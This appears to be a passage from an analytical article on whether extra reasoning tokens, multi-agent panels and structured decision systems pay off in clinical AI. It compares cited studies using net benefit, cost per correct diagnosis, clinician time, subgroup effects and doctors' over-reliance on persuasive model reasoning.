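The harm of one unnecessary treatment is therefore p ÷ (1 − p) times the benefit of one necessary treatment. This ratio is the odds of the threshold. A doctor with a threshold of 10% accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so a false positive counts as one ninth of a true positive. For N patients,

net benefit = true positives ÷ N − (false positives ÷ N) × p ÷ (1 − p).

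*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) expresses the same weighting in terms of correct predictions, with a correct positive worth 1 and a correct negative worth p ÷ (1 − p).

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and the threshold is 10%. With short reasoning, a system finds 80% of the sick patients (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the healthy ones (its specificity). Longer reasoning raises sensitivity to 84% but lowers specificity to 88%.

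| Strategy | True positives | False positives | Accuracy | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 90.0% | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Short reasoning | 80 | 90 | 89.0% | 0.070 |
| Longer reasoning | 84 | 108 | 87.6% | 0.072 |

Longer reasoning makes the system less accurate, and treating nobody would be more accurate than either version. But longer reasoning has the higher net benefit. For every 1,000 patients, it finds four more sick patients and treats 18 more healthy ones. Those 18 unnecessary treatments offset two true positives, which leaves a net gain of two. If longer reasoning costs $0.12 more per patient, the hospital pays $120 for this gain, or $60 per net true positive, which is a low price for finding almost any disease worth treating.

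The result depends on the threshold. Longer reasoning is better only if 18 false positives count for less than four true positives, which means a threshold below about 18%. If the treatment is risky and doctors would give it only above 20%, they should prefer short reasoning even if tokens were free. (This assumes that the system answers only yes or no. If it gives probabilities, the hospital can also move the cut-off.)

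The gain is also uncertain. Suppose longer reasoning finds 10 sick patients that short reasoning missed but misses 6 that short reasoning found, and adds 40 false positives while removing 22. The 95% interval then runs from a loss of about six net true positives per 1,000 patients to a gain of about ten. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus one net true positive per 1,000 would take about 64,000 patients. The extra tokens would cost less than $8,000, but confirming which patients had the disease would cost far more.

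*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) notes that recent reporting guidelines for clinical prediction models recommend or at least mention decision-curve analysis or net benefit. It also points out that two models can have the same net benefit with different mixes of errors. A system with 84 true positives and 126 false positives would have a net benefit of 0.070, the same as short reasoning, but it would send 40 more patients for treatment, which may matter to a hospital with only one scanner.

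Comparing a model with treating everyone is important because the model can do worse. In *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026), a model that detects a heart-valve defect did better than treating everyone only at thresholds above about 23%, because the defect was common among the patients studied.

In *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)*, Yu, Dippel and colleagues (2025) predicted which of 30,021 Swedish patients with heart failure would die within a year, so that those at high risk could be offered care at home. Clinicians then assigned illustrative values to each outcome. Home care improved quality of life by 1.0 for patients who would die within the year and by 0.5 for those who would survive. Leaving a dying patient in standard care reduced it by 1.0. On these values home care is better for every patient, and the values for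 healthcare spending also favour it for everyone. A hospital that accepted these values would offer home care to all patients, so spending tokens on better predictions would bring no benefit.

### Reasoning length on medical questions

Studies of medical questions mostly find that longer reasoning reduces errors at first and then stops helping. In *m1*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on worked solutions to medical questions and varied how many tokens the models could use for thinking. Accuracy rose as the limit increased to about 4,000 tokens and could fall beyond that. They also forced models to continue by replacing the end of their reasoning with the word "Wait". This helped little and sometimes turned correct answers into wrong ones, because further reasoning from a mistaken medical belief can lead away from the right answer.

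Huang and colleagues concluded that missing knowledge was the main obstacle. A larger model helped much more than longer reasoning. After training on the same 1,000 examples, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.8% accuracy across ten question sets, while a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 68.2%.

Other studies put the useful length of thinking even lower. *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning* (2025) reports that thinking improved performance by 5 to 20% and that most tasks did best with 256 to 512 tokens, although neurology and gastroenterology needed more than cardiology. *MedPsy* (2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter medical model that kept 96.6% of its uncapped score with 300 thinking tokens and 99.3% with 900.

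The last gains in accuracy can be inexpensive even when accuracy plateaus early. If the uncapped score in *MedPsy* were 70%, going from 300 to 900 tokens would add 1.9 points. At $10 per million tokens, those extra tokens would cost at most 0.6 cents per question, or 32 cents per additional correct answer. A cap on thinking tokens may not limit the total cost, because a model can continue reasoning in its final answer. A general Qwen model in the same test may have done this, since it reached the 300-token cap on 99% of questions and wrote longer final answers.

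The results above come from small models answering questions with fixed answers. McFadyen and colleagues tested six frontier models on 100 conversations from HealthBench Hard, which grades open-ended health advice against criteria written by physicians. Raising the token budget from the usual 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points on average, and all six models levelled off within the usual budget. AISI attributes this to weak feedback, but the paper allows for other causes, including missing knowledge and a grader that doesn't distinguish good answers from better ones.

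Some ways of using tokens did help on HealthBench. An answer counted as a success if it scored above the median of 0.38. The best of an agent's submissions succeeded 14.2 percentage points more often than the first, and 90% of that gain came within three submissions. Dividing the 10 million tokens among ten independent attempts raised the success rate from 50.1% to 78.4%.

Both results count only the answer that scored best on the physicians' criteria, which a clinic doesn't have for its own patients. When the researchers scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell more on HealthBench than on any other benchmark, because the models often replaced a good answer with a worse one and couldn't reliably identify their best advice.

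### Panels of specialists

Hospital doctors discuss difficult cases in panels, and several systems imitate this. Lu, Lin and Zhang (2026), in *One Panel Does Not Fit All*, describe CAMP, which chooses its panel to suit the case. A model acting as attending physician reads the patient's notes, gives a first verdict on each candidate diagnosis and picks three specialist roles. Each specialist votes to keep or reject each diagnosis, or abstains. If most specialists vote and they agree, their verdict stands. If most abstain, the first verdict stands. If the votes conflict, the attending model weighs the specialists' arguments and decides.

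The test used 2,000 hospital stays with up to three diagnoses each, mixed with wrong candidates. These are results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Method | Tokens per case | F1 | Cases with every diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1,900 | 78.68 | 44.25% |
| Vote over ten samples | 19,000 | 78.91 | 45.05% |
| Several agents with identical prompts | 6,300 | 85.84 | 66.55% |
| CAMP | 15,500 | 87.50 | 67.10% |

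Voting over ten samples used ten times the tokens of a single answer for almost no gain, about 2.1 million extra tokens per additional fully correct case. By the same measure, moving from a single answer to several agents took about 20,000 tokens, and moving from there to CAMP took about 1.7 million. CAMP's gain over the several agents was 11 cases out of 2,000, which could easily be chance. At $10 per million, 1.7 million tokens would cost only $17, so a hospital should worry more about whether the gain is real than about the price.

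Lu and colleagues attribute the poor result of the ten-sample vote to all the samples coming from the same prompt, but the agents in the third row also shared a prompt. Lu and colleagues also report running every call at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness. If that included the ten samples, they were nearly identical and voting could change little. The gain in the third row may then come from how that method words the task, not from the voting.

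The ranking also changed with the model. With GPT-OSS-20B, several agents with identical prompts did worse than a single answer. With Gemma 3 27B, two simpler multi-agent methods slightly beat CAMP. With GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, CAMP raised the share of fully correct cases by one percentage point, from 74.65% to 75.65%. Replacing Llama with GPT-5.4 and asking for a single answer raised that share by 30 percentage points.

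On 200 cases, F1 rose from 64.8 with one specialist to 69.0 with three. Panels of four to seven specialists brought no further gain, scoring between 67.2 and 68.2.

*Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found even less value in extra steps. The study used records from the first 18 months of follow-up to predict outcomes at 24 months, such as high blood pressure, for 2,489 young patients with type 2 diabetes and 4,018 with type 1. Its system, Cedar, makes five calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6 per patient. One call reasons from cited values in the record, one audits the citations, and three repeat the reasoning so that the system can average the results.

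AUC is the probability that a model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't. In type 2 diabetes, the language model Cedar had an average AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.700 for conventional statistical models. In type 1, the averages were 0.756 and 0.631. Cedar cost $0.099 per patient, while the statistical models cost less than a thousandth of a cent. Ten cents is trivial in a children's hospital, so the high-stakes argument favours Cedar.

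A single call to the same model did about as well as the five calls, with an average difference in AUC of 0.009. The one exception among four models was Llama 3.3 70B, where the full pipeline added 0.099. Palacios and colleagues think that the data limit accuracy, and more reasoning can't recover information that the record doesn't contain. A model that saw only the past course of the outcome it was predicting reached an AUC of 0.79, and Cedar with the whole record reached 0.81 on the same patients.

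The study also shows that accuracy can be misleading when an outcome is rare. On the rarer outcomes in type 2 diabetes, Cedar was wrong 58% of the time and the conventional models 15%. The conventional models did well by predicting that hardly anyone would have the outcome, while Cedar flagged many more patients. AUC, however, doesn't measure how many false alarms a system raises at the cut-off a clinic would use. Comparing net benefit at an agreed threshold would show which system is more useful.

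### Structured decisions at a fraction of the cost

Some newer systems use much less computation because they don't make the decision in generated text. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, which sends a series of multiple-choice questions, such as which test to order next, to Jev, the hosted model from Rafe and Das's study of decision gates. A simple program then carries out the action to which Jev assigns the highest probability.

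The researchers compared it with MIRA-v2, a text-based agent, on 546 emergency admissions covering 12 diseases. Both systems could request examination findings, laboratory results and scans from the patient's record.

| System | Correct diagnoses | Cost per case | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care | 86.5% | $0.0024 | 2.2 s |
| MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | $0.0376 | 92.7 s |
| MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | 89.9% | $0.1266 | 92.4 s |
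| MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | $0.1460 | 100.1 s |

Decision2Care dominates the GPT-OSS version, at least on these averages. The GLM-5 version is on the frontier but below the convex hull, so only a hospital unwilling to mix systems at random would have reason to choose it. Moving from Decision2Care to Claude Sonnet 5 costs $2.76 per additional correct diagnosis. No hospital would refuse that price, so if tokens are the only cost counted, the high stakes easily justify the extra spending.

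Cheap work-ups can also help a hospital know when to distrust a diagnosis. MIRA-v2's best measure of confidence requires five work-ups of the same case, which would cost $0.73 with Claude Sonnet 5. Decision2Care needs only one. In the 49.3% of admissions where it was most confident, it was right 98.5% of the time. A hospital could pass only the other half to Claude, much as deferral systems for clinical text do, at an average of about 7.6 cents per case. The overall accuracy would depend on how often Claude is right in those harder cases.

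*MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to conversations with patients. A cheap language model turns the patient's answers into structured findings and words the next question. A separate program updates the probability of each disease by Bayes' rule and picks the question that should reduce the uncertainty most. It stops when one disease's probability passes a set threshold, and gives no diagnosis if none does within the allowed number of questions. A clinic can raise the threshold to reduce wrong diagnoses, but more patients will then be referred.

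On 100 simulated patients, MoBayes with GPT-5.4-nano diagnosed 82% of cases correctly, using 16,400 tokens per case. MEDDxAgent, an elaborate agent system using the same language model, diagnosed 45% correctly with 108,300 tokens per case. But MoBayes took its probabilities from over a million training records in the same synthetic dataset, information the other systems lacked. When a language model supplied the probabilities instead, MoBayes with a small model matched the large model's accuracy at about a tenth of the price per token, though the accuracy figure for MoBayes excludes cases in which it gave no diagnosis.

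On 100 cases based on medical exam questions, MoBayes was right 70% of the time with 18,900 tokens, while a version of MEDDxAgent restricted to a fixed list of diseases was right 80% of the time with 69,000. MoBayes can't diagnose a disease missing from its list, and its evaluation included no real patients. The evidence so far supports structured decisions as a low-token starting point, but not as a replacement for stronger language models.

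### Which errors deliberation removes

Claude Sonnet 5's lead of 5.2 points over Decision2Care looks different when broken down by disease:

| Disease | Admissions | Decision2Care | MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflamed gallbladder | 129 | 77.7% | 91.0% |
| Blood clot in the lung | 15 | 92.0% | 84.0% |
| Heart attack | 13 | 69.2% | 86.2% |
| Meningitis | 9 | 100.0% | 82.2% |
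| Bleeding around the brain | 7 | 42.9% | 40.0% |

The gallbladder cases account for about 60% of the Claude version's lead. In most of its errors on these cases, Decision2Care recognised the gallstones but missed the inflammation, which can still matter a great deal to the patient. Across the 44 admissions for the other four diseases in the table, all of which can kill quickly, Decision2Care averaged about 35 correct diagnoses and the Claude version 34. The Claude version cost sixty times as much and made more correct diagnoses overall, but it showed no gain on these four diseases combined, although the groups are too small to rule out a gain.

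Harmful errors in a system's clinical advice are often omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) presents 1,100 tasks based on questions that primary-care doctors sent to specialists. Experts rated the potential harm of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular test. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026) found the same imbalance in six models. Their average scores for harm by omission ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while four of the six scored below 0.5 for harmful advice.

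A discussion that strikes out doubtful suggestions could therefore make advice look more careful while leaving out something the patient needs. This did not happen in CAMP's test of panel size. Going from one specialist to three raised the share of accepted diagnoses that were right from 62.4% to 67.5%, and the share of true diagnoses that the panel accepted from 70.8% to 74.3%.

*First, do NOHARM* also reports that teams of AI agents outperformed general-purpose models working alone. This is the most direct evidence that deliberation can reduce harmful errors as well as errors in general. To show that teamwork caused the improvement, a researcher would need to compare the teams with independent answers generated at the same cost.

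### Waiting time, tests and clinicians' attention

A delay of a minute and a half makes no medical difference to most patients, but it can be expensive if a doctor waits for the answer. If the doctor's time costs $120 an hour, the 98 extra seconds that MIRA-v2 takes with Claude Sonnet 5 cost $3.26, about 22 times as much as its tokens. Including this cost raises the price of an additional correct diagnosis from $2.76 to about $66. Most of the waiting cost disappears if the doctor sees another patient in the meantime. Lu and colleagues warn that a system that makes several calls per case may be impractical where staff need a quick answer.

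In a working hospital, tests also take time and cost money. Decision2Care and MIRA-v2 don't count either, because they retrieve results that are already in the record. If a scan costs $300, avoiding one would pay for six million output tokens at GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million. Deliberation can therefore pay for itself by making a test unnecessary, or cost far more than its tokens by leading to extra tests.

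Microsoft's research on sequential diagnosis measures cost by the price of tests. The system simulates a panel of physicians and chooses the next question or test at each step. According to Bao and colleagues, it was more accurate than generalist physicians on published case records and emergency encounters. A cost-accuracy frontier based on test prices can reverse a ranking by tokens, because a system that uses more tokens but orders fewer tests has a lower measured cost.

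Clinicians' attention is scarce, and more money can't quickly fix that. Jev was also one of the five models that You and colleagues compared on triage. It cost two cents per thousand decisions, compared with 72 cents for GPT Sol. But in 37 of 135 test decisions, the right action was to ask for more information first, and Jev chose it in only three, while GPT Sol chose it in ten.

Adding a separate question about whether Jev had enough information flagged 36 of the 37 cases that needed more, but also 53 of the other 98. The question adds two cents per thousand decisions, so the token cost is negligible here. Compared with the original version, this one catches 33 more cases and raises 52 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile if giving advice too early once does more harm than about 1.6 unnecessary rounds of questions, which take patients' time and possibly staff time.

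The same accounting changes the example of 1,000 patients. Longer reasoning gives 22 more positive results, four of them correct. Suppose each extra positive leads to a $200 test and ten minutes of a clinician's time, and the longer output takes an extra 30 seconds to read for every patient.

| Extra cost for 1,000 patients | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tokens | $120 |
| Tests | $4,400 |
| Clinicians' time, 12 hours at $120 | $1,440 |
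| Total | $5,960 |

The price of a net true positive rises from $60 to $2,980, and tokens make up 2% of it. That may still be a good price for finding a serious disease. But if the doctors who set the 10% threshold already considered these costs, adding them would count them twice. It is cleaner to base the threshold on health alone and list the money and staff time separately.

### Patient outcomes and differences between groups

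None of these frontiers measures whether patients got better. Bao and colleagues scored each answer against the diagnosis recorded for the admission, which can be wrong or incomplete. By that standard, physicians in an earlier study correctly diagnosed 77.6% of a sample of such cases, and Decision2Care reached 84.6% on a matching mix of diseases. But an extra correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it changes the treatment in time. A system can also name the right disease after ordering an unnecessary and risky test.

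Rare but dangerous cases have little effect on average accuracy. Meningitis made up nine of the 546 admissions, so a system that missed every one would lose only 1.6 points of accuracy. Even catching all nine would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 28%. A hospital concerned about meningitis needs a separate test with many more cases, and net benefit calculated at a threshold suited to that disease.

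Averages can also hide harm to one group of patients. Suppose 80 of the 100 sick patients in the example belong to one group and 20 to another, and the model finds 80% of each group with short reasoning. With longer reasoning, it might find 72 of the 80 and 12 of the 20. Overall sensitivity would rise from 80% to 84%, but sensitivity in the smaller group would fall to 60%. A single point on a frontier can't show this, so evaluators should calculate sensitivity and net benefit for each group.

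Figures for a group of patients are reliable only if the data represent that group. Palacios and colleagues could assess each outcome only in children with the necessary records. Not every child completes laboratory screening, and they warn that the children they assessed may differ from the rest. Lu and colleagues used English-language notes from a single American hospital and did not formally audit for bias. Decision2Care's main test drew on the same hospital, so the two studies don't show how either system would perform elsewhere.

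### How clinicians use the output

A clinical system usually advises a doctor who makes the decision, so the benefit depends on what the doctor does with the advice. If doctors in the example acted on only half of the changes that longer reasoning makes, whether right or wrong, the gain would shrink from two net true positives to one. The token cost would stay the same, so each net true positive would cost $120 instead of $60.

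Doctors can do better than this if they accept the good advice and reject the bad, but a persuasive explanation can make that harder. Palacios and colleagues gave two paediatric endocrinologists the evidence and reasoning behind 63 of Cedar's predictions, but not the probability it stated, and asked which prediction the reasoning supported. One specialist agreed with Cedar in 92.1% of cases and the other in 88.9%. Cedar was wrong in 31 of the 63 cases. At least one specialist repeated the error in 29 of those, and both did in 24.

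Made-up evidence can't explain this, because only four of the 70,246 values that Cedar cited from patients' records across the study didn't match those records. The reasoning cited real facts and still led to wrong predictions. The specialists saw only the evidence Cedar had selected, so doctors with the full record might catch more of its errors. But a hospital can't assume that a doctor's review will remove them, or that more detailed reasoning will make the review more effective. To find out, it has to compare the outcomes of patients whose doctors use the system with those of patients whose doctors don't.
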